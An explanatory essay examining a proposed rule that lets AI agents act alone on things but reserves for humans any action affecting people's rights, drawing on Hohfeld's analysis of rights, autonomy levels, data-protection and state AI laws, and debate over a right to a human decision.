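# Restricting AI autonomy by whether an action affects people or only things

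## The rule and the terms needed to discuss it

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools or machines. Besides producing text as a chatbot does, it can delete a file, pay an invoice or close a valve. Whoever runs an agent must decide how much it may do without human involvement. One option is the people-or-things rule, which lets the agent act alone on things such as servers, cables, stock and data, but requires a human to decide any action that affects a person's rights.

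Parts of the rule already exist. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts certain decisions that a machine makes about a person without human involvement. Governments are debating which decisions to use force must be left to humans. Makers of agent software have the agent stop and ask its user before some actions. None of these is the whole rule, and nobody appears to have proposed it as a single principle. The nearest statement, Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Agency*, covers only the half about people, who "should hold ultimate authority over decisions that affect their rights and vital interests". Read literally, that gives authority to the person whose rights are at stake. The people-or-things rule is weaker because it requires only that some human decide, so a bank employee who refuses a stranger's loan application satisfies it.

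### Agents, tools and actions

Definitions of an agent vary but overlap considerably. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as a compound software system that contains one or more AI models and acts within an environment. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Claude developer Anthropic, defines it as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or messaging other agents.

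A language model on its own only generates text, so an agent acts through tools. The developer gives the model a list of tools and a format for requesting them. When the model's output contains such a request, known as a tool call, the surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which generates the next request. This cycle repeats until the agent finishes or stops to ask something. Under the rule, an action is a step by which the agent changes something outside itself, so a tool call that only reads a log file is not an action.

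Software can block an action or send it to a human between the request and its execution. At that point, the software may have only the name of a tool and a few values. *Right-to-Act* (2026), a proposal for checks that run before an AI system's decision takes effect, lists examples of decisions with external effects: account disablement, payment release, infrastructure modification, access revocation, and medical routing. The list mixes actions that affect people with actions that affect things, and some entries could be either. A payment release, for example, might settle the company's own electricity bill or return a tenant's deposit.

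### A bank and an electricity supplier

Two imaginary companies make the rule easier to test. The first is a bank with two groups of agents. One group maintains the servers by installing updates, restarting crashed programs and deleting files past their retention date. The other processes loan applications. It reads payslips and credit records, works out what the applicant can afford, and is technically able to approve the loan, refuse it, or offer a smaller one at a higher interest rate.

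The second company is an electricity supplier that also runs its local network. Its network agents balance supply and demand by charging and discharging batteries, switching lines and calling on generators. Its account agents issue bills, arrange payment plans and can disconnect a customer in debt by sending a command to the meter.

The rule gives the expected results in easy cases. The bank's agents may restart a crashed server without human approval, and the supplier's agents may charge a battery. A loan officer has to decide whether to refuse an application, and a human has to decide whether a family loses its electricity.

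### A permission and a reservation

The rule consists of two separate claims. Write *R* for the set of all actions that affect some person's rights.

- **Permission:** if an action is outside *R*, the agent may take it without a human decision.
- **Reservation:** if an action is in *R*, a human must decide it.

Someone can accept either claim without the other. A privacy lawyer might insist on the reservation and have no view on servers. An engineer might welcome the permission but want humans to approve only the account actions that are hard to reverse. If both claims are accepted, only membership of *R* matters. An action's cost, danger and reversibility (how fully, how quickly and at what cost someone can undo it) have no weight of their own.

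The permission fails when it allows too much. Suppose the bank's server agents delete files that look like duplicates, but the files are the only proof that certain customers repaid their loans. The action looked like housekeeping but belonged in *R*. Better sorting would have prevented that mistake, but the permission can fail even when every action is sorted correctly. An agent that wipes the bank's own market forecasts overnight may destroy years of work without infringing anyone's rights. That action lies outside *R*, so the agent is free to take it.

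The reservation fails when it covers too much. Suppose the supplier's account agents discover that the company has overcharged 40,000 customers by a few pounds each. Every refund changes what the company owes a particular person, so on a strict reading a human must make 40,000 separate decisions before all the customers are repaid, and it is hard to see what any of those decisions would add. In other cases the delay itself does the harm. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, point out that a driverless vehicle must make split-second decisions to avoid accidents, with no time to consult a human controller. Braking for a pedestrian affects a person, so a reservation with no exception for emergencies would require the car to wait for a human decision.

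Fixing one half can leave the other broken or make it worse. If the bank and the supplier count more actions as affecting people, they may save the proofs of repayment but not the forecasts, and the queue of refunds will grow.

*Human-controllable AI* (2025) instead proposes allocating authority by level of risk. It would give AI full decision-making autonomy over low-risk routine activities, and its examples are data input and basic customer support. Under the people-or-things rule, it would not be safe to give AI autonomy over either category as a whole, because data input at a bank can mean altering somebody's credit record and customer support involves dealing with people.

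### Deciding, watching and reviewing

"A human must decide" can mean several things in practice, and the differences matter to the person affected. At the bank, an agent might prepare a refusal and hold it until a loan officer has read the file and decided. At the supplier, an engineer might watch the network agents work and be able to stop them. Or an employee might reopen a case only after an applicant has received a machine's refusal and complained.

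Only the loan officer makes a human decision in the sense the rule requires, and only if the officer has the authority, information and time to reach a different result. An officer who has four seconds per file, or who may not depart from the recommendation, does not meet this condition. If no human takes a meaningful part, the result is an automated decision. The employee who reopens the complaint carries out a human review, which is reconsideration after a machine has decided, usually at the affected person's request. A review can reverse a loan refusal, but it cannot undo harm already suffered, such as a family's week without heating. The engineer's power to intervene helps only if harm develops slowly enough for a person to notice and act.

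It is less clear whether a standing instruction counts as a human decision about each action that follows from it. An opinion piece in TechFinitive argues that when an organisation authorises an agent in advance, people still make the decision, but they make it earlier, when they settle which categories of decision the agent may make and which resources it may affect. That seems right for actions that affect only servers, but doubtful for actions that affect people. A bank director who orders an agent to refuse every applicant below a certain score has decided on a policy. The director knows nothing about the individual applicants the agent later refuses, and so had no opportunity to reach a different result in their cases.

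People who work with agents tend to shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent as they gain experience. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requires the user to approve each action by default. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions gave it full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this share passed 40% by the 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners, which Anthropic takes as a sign of active monitoring. That interpretation is reasonable for programming, where the person watching is usually the person who wanted the work done, but a loan applicant cannot watch or interrupt the bank's agent.

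### Five levels of autonomy

The most useful terms for these arrangements come from Feng and colleagues, who define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its design lets it operate without user involvement. They distinguish this from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention, which depends partly on the tools available. An agent that runs all day unsupervised but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. A bank can therefore enforce the reservation either by giving its loan agents no tool for issuing refusals or by giving them the tool and requiring approval to use it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which adapts the same levels for regulated industries, describes laws such as the GDPR and the EU's AI Act as limiting agency by restricting which data and systems an agent may access, and limiting autonomy by reserving certain decisions for humans.

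The five levels take their names from the user's role. The right-hand column below applies them to the bank's loan desk.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | At the loan desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work; the agent helps on request | The officer assesses the application and asks the agent for a calculation |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares planning and work, and can take over at any time | The agent checks payslips while the officer studies the credit record |
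| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences, without direct control | The agent assesses the case and asks how to treat irregular income |
| 4 | Approver | Resolves blockers and signs off consequential actions | The agent completes the case and asks the officer to confirm a refusal |
| 5 | Observer | Reads activity logs and can shut everything off | The agent approves or refuses; the officer sees a list |

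Feng and colleagues assign a level to a whole agent, while the people-or-things rule applies to each action, so one agent might run at level 5 for one step and level 4 for the next. The permission allows level 5 for anything outside *R*. This is more permissive than Feng and colleagues, who think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They think it may be justified in, for example, a closed environment that cannot affect the outside world, but a bank's working servers do affect the outside world.

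The reservation can operate at level 4 if refusing a loan is on the list of actions that need approval. Feng and colleagues leave two problems open at this level. An agent may be unable to reliably tell which actions are consequential, and a disengaged user may approve whatever appears on the screen. The rule narrows the first problem to whether an action affects someone's rights, but that isn't obviously easier to detect.

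Feng and colleagues' definition of a user also differs from what the rule needs, because it covers whoever issues the initial request, including another AI system. An agent could therefore be at level 4 when its approver is a second agent and no human has decided anything. The user is often not the person who bears the consequences. An affected person is anyone whose rights or interests an action changes, whether or not they use the system. techUK, a British technology trade association, refers to this wider group when it argues that customers, employees and citizens must be able to understand how an agent reached its decisions and how to challenge them.

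### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

Agents now work for long stretches without a person approving each step. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, a developer's log published in November, Blahunka (2026) timed one night in which Claude Code agents built 11 features of a phone app in 14.6 hours. One AI session acted as manager, approving each plan and merging the code after two AI reviewers had checked it. The model was working for only 26% of the time. The log covers one developer and one app, but measurements in clock time are rare.

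Most published figures instead measure how long a task would take a person. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports such estimates from inside OpenAI. In October 2026, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human intervention, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better models may not explain the whole rise.

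In tests outside the workplace, AI completes much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that in a November update from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, leading models finish tasks that take a human about a working week but do less well where the work calls for judgment. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that such benchmarks favour tidy tasks, and calculates that at an 80% success rate the benchmark-based estimates are 33 times what OpenAI measured in its own work. The workplace figures are the better guide for a bank deciding what to delegate. Even these figures raise the problem, because an agent that finishes a third of half-day tasks unaided can take many actions between human checks.

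*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would have taken half the working week. A company like this cannot have a person decide every action, so it needs a way to choose which ones a person will see. The people-or-things rule would send loan refusals and disconnections to a person and leave the servers and batteries to the agents. It also assumes that someone can tell, before an action happens, whether it will affect people or only things.

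## What it means for an action to affect a person

A company applying the people-or-things rule needs a test for which actions affect someone's rights (the set *R*). The plausible tests disagree about most ordinary cases. The rule, read literally, may not even cover refusing a loan, its standard example.

### A right over a thing is a claim against people

The phrase "people or things" suggests that a person's rights and the treatment of objects are separate matters. On the canonical legal analysis of rights, they are not. That analysis comes from Hohfeld's *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913). Wesley Hohfeld, an American law professor, noticed that lawyers used the word "right" for four different relations, each between one person and another:

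- A claim is a right in the strict sense. If X has a claim that Y stay off X's land, Y owes X a duty to stay off.
- A privilege is the absence of a duty. X may walk on the land because X has no duty to stay off it.
- A power is the ability to change legal relations, for instance by selling the land or signing a contract.
- An immunity is protection against somebody else's power to change them.

*Supplement to Rights* (Wenar and Cruft, 2025) identifies four kinds of rights in owning a computer. The owner has a privilege to use it, a claim that others not use it, a power to give up or transfer these rights, and an immunity against others altering them. All four are relations between the owner and other people, not between the owner and the computer.

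A contract usually gives one person a claim against one other, but everyone has to respect ownership. Sreenivasan (2024), in *Rights in Rem and the Multital Ménagerie*, explains that Hohfeld's later work treats ownership as many separate claims. The owner of a field has one claim against B that B stay off, another against C, and so on for everyone else in the world. So an agent that scrapes a parked car affects a right, namely the owner's claim against whoever runs the agent, even if the car is empty.

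The property theorist James Penner objects that this makes duties far too hard to know about, because people would have to find out who owns each thing before they knew to leave it alone. Sreenivasan concedes that such a demand would be unreasonable and adds a general rule that anyone who knows a thing is of a kind people usually own, and that it isn't theirs, can infer a duty to the owner, whoever that is. An agent could make the same inference, but it would need to know what kind of thing it is about to change and whether the thing belongs to its principal, the person or organisation it works for.

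Some theorists disagree with Hohfeld and still regard property as a relation between a person and a thing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004, revised January 2026). Newman (2017), in *Hohfeld and the Theory of in Rem Rights*, argues that Hohfeld misses how useful it is to distinguish rights in things from rights against particular people. The distinction fits daily life, since drivers avoid scraping parked cars without thinking about the owners. But it does little for the people-or-things rule, because even if ownership is a relation between a person and a car, damage to the car still affects that person's right.

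American courts have faced a similar distinction, between personal rights and property rights. A finance company sued a borrower named Lynch over an unpaid note and, before serving her with the court papers, garnished her savings account, which tied up the money to cover the debt. She challenged the state law that allowed this. A lower court dismissed her case, partly because it read the federal statute she relied on as protecting only personal rights. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Lynch v. Household Finance Corp* (1972), holding that there is no real dichotomy between the two kinds of rights and that such a limit would be virtually impossible to apply. "Property does not have rights. People have rights," Justice Potter Stewart wrote for the majority. The case was about which disputes federal courts may hear, so it doesn't settle how to classify an agent's actions. But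 classifying those actions raises the same difficulty, because a savings account is both an entry in a bank's database and the money somebody needs for next month's rent.

If every claim over a thing counts, the AI may act autonomously only on things that its principal owns and nobody else has a stake in. A bank's own market forecasts qualify, but a server full of customer records may not.

On Hohfeld's analysis, an action can also deprive a person of something they want without violating any claim they hold. A loan applicant normally has no claim to the bank's money, so a refusal breaches no duty to lend. Hohfeld's example is a dish of shrimp salad. Its owners tell X to eat it if he can, but do not promise to stay out of the way. If one of them then holds the dish so firmly that X cannot eat, nobody has violated X's rights. If "rights" means claims, the rule would reserve the action that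 scrapes the car for a human but might let the agent refuse the loan.

### Five tests

A workable rule therefore needs a more exact account of "affects a person". There are at least five candidates:

- (a) The target test: the agent aims the action at an identified person, as when it sends a command to one customer's meter.
- (b) The legal-position test: the action changes somebody's claims, duties, privileges, powers or immunities.
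- (c) The circumstances test: the action foreseeably and significantly changes somebody's life in practice, whatever their legal position.
- (d) The data test: the action uses personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person.
- (e) The claim test: the action touches something in which someone other than the agent's principal has a claim.

The target and data tests are the easiest to build into software, because the answer is often visible in the tool call, for example as a customer number or a date of birth. Both tests miss actions that affect people without naming them. Sreenivasan imagines a man carrying an anvil who thinks of tossing it off a bridge while strangers pass below. He isn't aiming at anyone and has no information about who they are, yet he plainly owes each of them a duty not to do it.

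Hohfeld's concept of operative facts is useful for the legal-position test. These are the facts that suffice to create or end a legal relation, as when one person's offer and another's acceptance create a contract. The test is broad, since it covers every routine sale, but it can miss the destruction of evidence. Hohfeld separates operative facts from evidential ones, which only help to prove that something happened. A signed agreement takes effect when one party delivers it to the other, and from then on the paper is only evidence. When the bank's proofs of repayment are deleted, the customers still owe nothing in law, so their legal position on the debt hasn't changed, even though they can no longer prove it. The deletion might therefore not count as affecting them under the legal-position test, though it would under the circumstances test if anyone foresaw the consequence.

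The circumstances test and the claim test give different results in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Jennifer owns a steel factory and may close it, even though closure may have the gravest impact on her employees and the town. An agent that closed the factory on her behalf would affect the employees under the circumstances test, because it would change their circumstances about as much as any business decision could. It would not affect them under the claim test, because they have no claim in the factory itself.

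The claim test also assumes that the principal needs no protection from the agent. That is reasonable when a bank's agent deletes the bank's forecasts, but less so when a personal assistant deletes its user's wedding photographs. The user may be heartbroken even though nobody else has a claim to the photographs.

Laws often combine tests. Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that have either a legal effect on a person or a similarly significant one, so meeting either the legal-position test or the circumstances test is enough. Much then depends on how courts interpret "similarly significant".

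### Ten actions

The table below applies each test to ten actions, assuming ordinary conditions. The web server runs the company's own public site and is back within seconds. The backup contains customer records. The household is behind on its bills but still has a supply contract, and the water company's customers have a claim to their supply. The photo account belongs to one user, who has not opened it for two years. The entries show how each test classifies an action, not whether an agent should take it.

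| Action | (a) Target | (b) Legal position | (c) Circumstances | (d) Data | (e) Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a web server | No | No | No | No | No |
| Delete an old backup | No | No | Depends | Yes | Depends |
| Refuse a loan | Yes | Barely | Yes | Yes | No |
| Approve a loan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Disconnect a household's electricity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Change a fraud-detection threshold | No | No | Depends | No | No |
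| Deactivate an employee's badge | Yes | Depends | Depends | Yes | No |
| Reroute water between mains | No | No | Depends | No | Yes |
| Rank job applicants for a recruiter | Yes | No | Depends | Yes | No |
| Delete a dormant photo account | Yes | Yes | Depends | Yes | Yes |

The five tests give the same result for only two actions, restarting the server and disconnecting the household. A company that required an action to pass every test could be sure of reserving only the disconnection and, if the pictures mattered to someone, the photo account. If it required an action to pass at least one test, it would reserve at least eight of the ten, and probably the fraud threshold as well, leaving the agent free to restart the server and do little else.

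The two loan decisions differ only under the legal-position test, where an approval has the larger effect. It creates a debt, with duties that may last for years. A refusal closes the application and, in some places, triggers a duty to give reasons, but otherwise leaves the applicant's legal position unchanged. People who worry about automated lending usually have refusals in mind, but an approval can also do serious damage if the borrower can't afford the repayments. A rule that reserved only refusals for human decision would therefore need some further justification.

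The target and data tests give the same result for nine of the ten actions. The exception is the backup, which contains personal data although the agent isn't aiming at anyone in it. Both tests miss the actions involving the fraud threshold and the water mains, which are likely to affect the most people. A company that relied on whichever test was easiest to automate would therefore leave these actions to the agent.

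The claim test covers the water mains but not the loan decisions or the job ranking, because applicants own neither the bank's money nor the vacancy. The rule is mainly meant for those decisions, so the claim test isn't enough by itself. It works better as an addition to the other tests, since it protects belongings that they may not cover.

How deactivating a badge affects an employee can depend on facts outside the tool call. The agent's software receives an employee number and the word "deactivate" in every case, but the command might replace a lost card, lock out a worker in the middle of a shift or carry out a dismissal. In Hohfeld's terms, permission to enter the building is a privilege, and deactivation changes the employee's legal position only if it withdraws that permission.

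The circumstances test comes closest to what people care about, but it is also the hardest to apply. It gives a firm answer for only four of the ten actions.

### Limiting the rule to the most important rights

A defender of the rule can accept Hohfeld's whole analysis but limit *R* to actions that affect a few important rights, such as liberty, livelihood, housing and equal treatment. Scraping a car would then fall outside *R* even though the car has an owner. This also solves the problem of the refused loan. The applicant has no claim to the money but has a claim not to be refused it because of race or sex, and every lending decision can respect or breach that claim.

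Penner describes some rights as "personality-poor", meaning they could just as well belong to someone else. A share in a company is worth the same to its next owner, whereas nobody can sell a right to vote or to marry. On this view, money can usually compensate for damage to property, and human attention should go to decisions that shape a particular person's life.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates technology that processes personal data and materially influences "consequential decisions". The decision must be about a consumer and relate to one of seven domains: education, employment, housing, financial or lending services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. The definition of a consequential decision covers providing a service as well as denying it, so an approved loan counts. It excludes activities relating to technologies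 used for system reliability and fraud prevention. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending legal challenge by xAI delays it.

Of the ten actions in the table, the Colorado definition would cover both loan decisions and the job ranking. It would also cover deactivating the badge if that amounted to dismissal. A private company disconnecting a household does not obviously fit any of the seven domains, although it is the only action that passes all five tests.

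That omission illustrates the first problem with narrowing, which is that somebody has to decide which rights matter most, and the decision is contestable. The American judge Learned Hand once asked why enjoying one's property is not a personal right. The legal scholar Archibald Cox, who quoted the question in *The Court and the Constitution* (1987), answered that courts rely on "value judgments distilled from our entire constitutional history" to justify giving stronger protection to freedoms such as speech. A bank writing rules for its agents has no such history. It would also be ranking the interests of its own customers and applicants, and would have an incentive to keep the list of protected interests short.

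Lists can also shrink while regulators are drafting them. California's privacy regulator began a formal rulemaking in November 2024 on automated technology used for "significant decisions". According to Hutnik, Burstein and Schneider's *The California Privacy Protection Agency Advances Regulations to Reign in AI*, the proposal covered finance, housing, education, employment, health care, insurance, criminal justice, and essential goods or services such as groceries, medicines and fuel. Household electricity would plausibly have belonged in that last group. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *New Updates to CCPA Regulations* (2025) reports that the final definition keeps only the first five. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* attributes its changes to public comments and further consideration. There may have been good reasons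 for each deletion, but anyone relying on a list of protected interests should expect people to argue over every entry.

A gap in the list would also matter more under the people-or-things rule than in a statute. If a decision falls outside Colorado's definition, the company escapes certain duties, but the statute does not require it to let a machine decide. Under the people-or-things rule, the agent may do alone anything the list omits. If the list protected only liberty, livelihood, housing and equal treatment, an agent could delete the dormant photo account without asking anyone, even if it held the only pictures of somebody's dead parent, which are about as far from personality-poor as possessions can be.

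Narrowing doesn't remove the need to investigate things, either. Before an agent has a van towed, someone must find out whether it is an ordinary possession, as it might be for a retired couple, or the owner's livelihood, as it might be for a self-employed plumber. Applying the rule would then be less a matter of separating people from things than of judging how badly a person depends on a thing, which brings back the circumstances test and its uncertain answers.

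### Indirect, collective and uncertain effects

Much of the uncertainty in the table comes from the word "affects", which is ambiguous in three ways, all of which arise when changing the fraud threshold. The change doesn't block any payment directly, because other software does that later. It applies to every customer at once, and it might not harm any particular customer.

If only direct effects counted, the rule would be easy to evade. An agent could rank 300 job applicants and a recruiter could read only the top ten, and the agent would not have directly rejected anyone. Colorado's law deals with this by covering any output that is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, including by ranking or scoring people. But counting every indirect effect would make the rule too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that any owner's use of land has consequences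 for others, both in space and in time. Much the same is true of using electricity, since charging a large battery slightly changes the price that other people pay. A reasonable limit is to stop counting effects once someone else makes an independent choice. The recruiter who reads only the top ten has not made an independent choice about the other 290, so the ranking counts as affecting them. If the recruiter reads every application before looking at the ranking, the case for counting it is much weaker.

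Collective effects raise two problems. The first is that small effects on individuals can add up to a large one. An agent that adds a 50p charge to a million accounts takes £500,000 from customers, yet no single customer is significantly affected. A circumstances test applied to one person at a time will always miss this. The second problem is how many decisions the rule requires. A single decision can cover many people when nothing about the individuals would change it. Sreenivasan's man on the bridge owes a separate duty to each person below, but he needs to make only one decision about the anvil. Similarly, one engineer can decide to reroute water for a whole district if the effect on everyone is much the same. If one house on the affected main has a home dialysis machine, somebody has to consider that house separately. Loan applications need separate decisions because the right answer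 depends on each applicant's finances.

Uncertain harm is harder still, because agents repeat the same action many times. Suppose each old backup has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of holding the last surviving record of something a customer needs. The probability of destroying at least one such record in *n* deletions is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 63% after 1,000 deletions. After 10,000, the expected number of lost records is ten. A rule that sorts actions one at a time would allow all 10,000, because each is very unlikely to affect anybody. But counting every remote possibility would put even the server restart in *R*, since a restart occasionally goes wrong at a bad moment.

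The company can avoid both results by having a human review the deletion policy's expected losses and approve it, then letting the agent carry it out. For backups that seems acceptable, because nobody can know at the time of approval which customers will lose a record. It is less acceptable when the agent could easily find out. If a quick search would have shown that a file was the only copy, and the company chose not to run one, it can't fairly call the harm to that customer a remote risk.

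## Why a person might be owed a human decision

Even a bank that could sort its agents' actions perfectly might ask what an applicant gains when a loan officer, rather than an agent, refuses the loan. A defender of the people-or-things rule can assemble a case for it from philosophy and legal scholarship. The case has five premises:

1. Some harms to people are beyond repair or payment, while most harms to things are not.
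2. Whoever decides about a person owes that person reasons, and a hearing from someone able to respond.
3. Someone answerable must stand behind the decision.
4. A human decision supplies the reasons, the hearing and the answerable person.
5. Nobody owes anything comparable to things, so letting an agent act on them alone costs little.

The first four premises support the reservation and the fifth supports the permission.

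The idea that a person might be owed a human decision predates AI agents. Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *From digital rights to international human rights* traces it to a French law of 1978, which banned sole reliance on automated profiling in certain decisions about human conduct. Jones (2017), in *The right to a human in the loop*, compares how Europe and the United States treated automation in data protection and privacy law. European law came to include a right to a human in the loop, intended to protect the dignity of the person whose data the computer processes, while American law promoted full automation and treated computers as fair and objective. The American view has some appeal because human decisions can be unfair, as when a manager fires someone over a grudge, so a defender of the rule can't assume that a human decision is more respectful.

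### Harms that payment cannot make good

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant distinguishes persons from things much as the rule does. He uses "things" for natural beings without reason, which have only relative worth as means to something else. Rational beings are, in his view, persons, ends in themselves whom nobody may use merely as means.

Kant also puts the contrast in terms of price. Something has a price if an equivalent can replace it, and dignity if it has no equivalent. What serves human needs, such as skill and hard work, has a market price, and what pleases us without meeting a need, such as wit, has an affective price. Only morality, and humanity so far as it is capable of morality, has dignity.

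On Kant's account, a bank can buy another server at the market price, but nobody can replace the applicant. That doesn't yet establish the first premise, which is about harms to persons rather than their worth. An irreplaceable person can still suffer a harm that money makes good, as when an electricity supplier overcharges a customer by £4 and refunds it with interest. Money does much less for someone left without heating for a winter or imprisoned for a year by mistake. The premise is true of harms like those, but the rule requires a human decision for every action that affects a person's rights, including the £4 overcharge.

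Irreplaceable things are also a problem for the premise. Suppose the supplier's network agent raises the water in a reservoir and floods the only valley where a certain plant grows, a library's agent erases the only recordings of a dead language, or a bulldozer flattens a sacred site. No payment brings any of these back. They have no equivalent by Kant's test, but he reserves dignity for morality and moral beings, so they don't fit easily into his scheme.

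A defender can reply that these losses are losses to people, such as the worshippers at the site or the descendants of those who spoke the language. That is convincing for the site, but less so for a plant that nobody had noticed. If the defender extends "affects people" to cover the plant, the rule separates the replaceable from the irreplaceable instead of people from things.

### Reasons and a hearing

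One reason to hear people is that they know things the decision-maker doesn't. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, applied for federal housing assistance and failed an automated background check that had flagged her in error. No one found the mistake until one conscientious person looked into it. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq takes this case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. He treats it as perhaps the most powerful example in favor of a right to a human decision, though he goes on to reject that right.

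The other reason applies even when there is no mistake to find. Kant says a lying promise wrongs its victim because the victim could not possibly agree to the way the liar is treating them. An unexplained refusal isn't a lie, but it leaves the applicant with nothing to agree or disagree with. On this view, the bank owes an explanation even to an applicant it correctly refused.

Huq objects that governments often act without giving reasons. Police officers stop people in the street, and the U.S. Supreme Court declines to hear cases, usually without explanation. This shows that the duty to give reasons has limits, though officials may also be neglecting it. A more damaging objection is that many legal rules fix in advance which facts count. If a benefit depends only on income and household size, a claimant can correct those two figures, but nothing else they say should change the result.

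Huq is less confident about the legal scholar T. R. S. Allan's version of the argument, which is that the law has a moral claim on citizens' allegiance only if they can take part in its proceedings as responsible equals. In a footnote, Huq admits to having perhaps no complete response, but doesn't find the idea compelling as a general matter. So the most thorough critique of the argument from respect doesn't refute it, at least where a state is deciding about its citizens.

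Allan's argument is harder to extend to companies. A bank doesn't claim anyone's allegiance, and an applicant can try another bank. The duty to hear is easier to defend for the electricity supplier, because a household can't choose a different local network. The duty also covers only some of the decisions that the rule reserves for humans. For example, none of the supplier's 40,000 overcharged customers needs a hearing before getting a refund.

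Even where the duty applies, it may not require a human to make the initial decision. Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue in *The Right to Contest AI* for an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process, the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Such a right allows a machine to decide first, provided that the challenge comes in time to prevent serious harm.

### Someone who answers for the decision

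Answering for a decision can mean compensating the affected person, or facing them and explaining the decision. An AI agent owns nothing, so it can't pay compensation, and fining it would be pointless.

The organisation behind the agent can pay, however. The bank chose the software, set the minimum score and keeps the profits. A court can order it to compensate an applicant, and a regulator can fine it, whether an officer or an agent issued the refusal. Making the officer answerable may even be unfair. *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop*, a study of automation in policing, concludes that employees' responsibility for decisions must not exceed their knowledge and their scope to decide, and that the organisation's own responsibility must have no gaps. An officer who signs 200 refusals a day without knowing how the software produced them can do very little to justify them, and the bank may find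 it useful to blame the officer.

A defender can reply that a bank's liability is no substitute for an explanation. The applicant may want to speak to somebody who can admit that the refusal was wrong and change it. That is a good reason for the bank to let applicants reach a person with real authority. But that person doesn't have to make every decision, so the bank can be answerable to applicants without reserving every decision for a person.

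Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, goes further and concludes that the right has failed on every ground people give for it, from accuracy to dignity. The paper instead proposes human involvement "before, after, and above the loop", with legal mechanisms for framing and contesting automated decisions. Such a scheme could include both the directors who approve a lending policy and the staff who hear complaints about it.

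### What a human adds

The argument so far is that people are owed reasons, a hearing and somebody answerable. Concluding that they are owed a human decision also requires showing that a human decision supplies these things and that a machine's decision can't.

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to previous cases or generalising from them. A model trained on old loans scores a new applicant by patterns in those loans. A loan officer may notice that all three of an applicant's missed payments came in the months after a bereavement, and conclude that they are little help in predicting next year's payments.

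Huq replies that a machine can take individual evidence into account and that people generalise too. General evidence is also good enough for some purposes. Huq adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop displays a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. The owner is out and believes the screen is blue because of the odds. A friend walks past and believes it because the screen looks blue. If it turns out not to have been blue, the owner was merely unlucky, but something has gone wrong with the friend's eyesight. Unlike the owner's evidence, the friend's depends on what the screen actually showed.

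Huq thinks the difference matters when the purpose is to deter, because people have less reason to behave well if punishment depends on the odds for people like them instead of on what they did. It matters much less for predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay. Individual justice therefore gives the borrower a weaker claim than an employee accused of stealing from the till, whose case depends on what already happened. But even the employee's claim is to a certain kind of evidence, which a machine might be able to weigh.

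Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* that people who judge should be open to judgment themselves, a condition they call role-reversibility. Jurors know that they could one day be on trial, which encourages them to think "there but for the grace of God" and makes the verdict a form of self-rule. They suggest that a legal system will be ready for robot jurors when it has robot defendants. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) maintain in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* that this reason for human judgment would hold even if machines became better in every utilitarian sense. They add that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle.

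No improvement in software would refute this argument, but it applies much better to jurors than to bank loan officers. Jurors come from the public and return to it, while a loan officer with a secure salary may never be in the applicant's position. Someone could also say that role-reversibility matters only because it makes judges careful and humane, in which case another arrangement with the same results would be enough.

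Huq points out that mercy is discretionary, so nobody has a right to it, and argues that the hope for mercy is therefore a poor foundation for a right to a human decision. That seems too quick. A family in debt has no right to have its supplier postpone a disconnection until after a funeral, but it may still have a strong interest in dealing with someone who could decide to postpone it.

Huq also doubts that people always feel more respected by a human. A welfare claimant may have to describe personal failings to a powerful stranger, who may dislike the claimant or rush the case. Users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, warn against concluding that machines are better because human decision-makers have faults, since decisions about humans involve special emotional and moral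 considerations. A claimant might prefer to give embarrassing details to a machine and still want a person to decide the claim.

A human decision can also fail to treat people as ends. In 2006 the German Constitutional Court struck down a provision that allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked aircraft in certain circumstances, but only if a government minister gave the order. The court objected that the state would be treating people as objects and depriving them of their rights.

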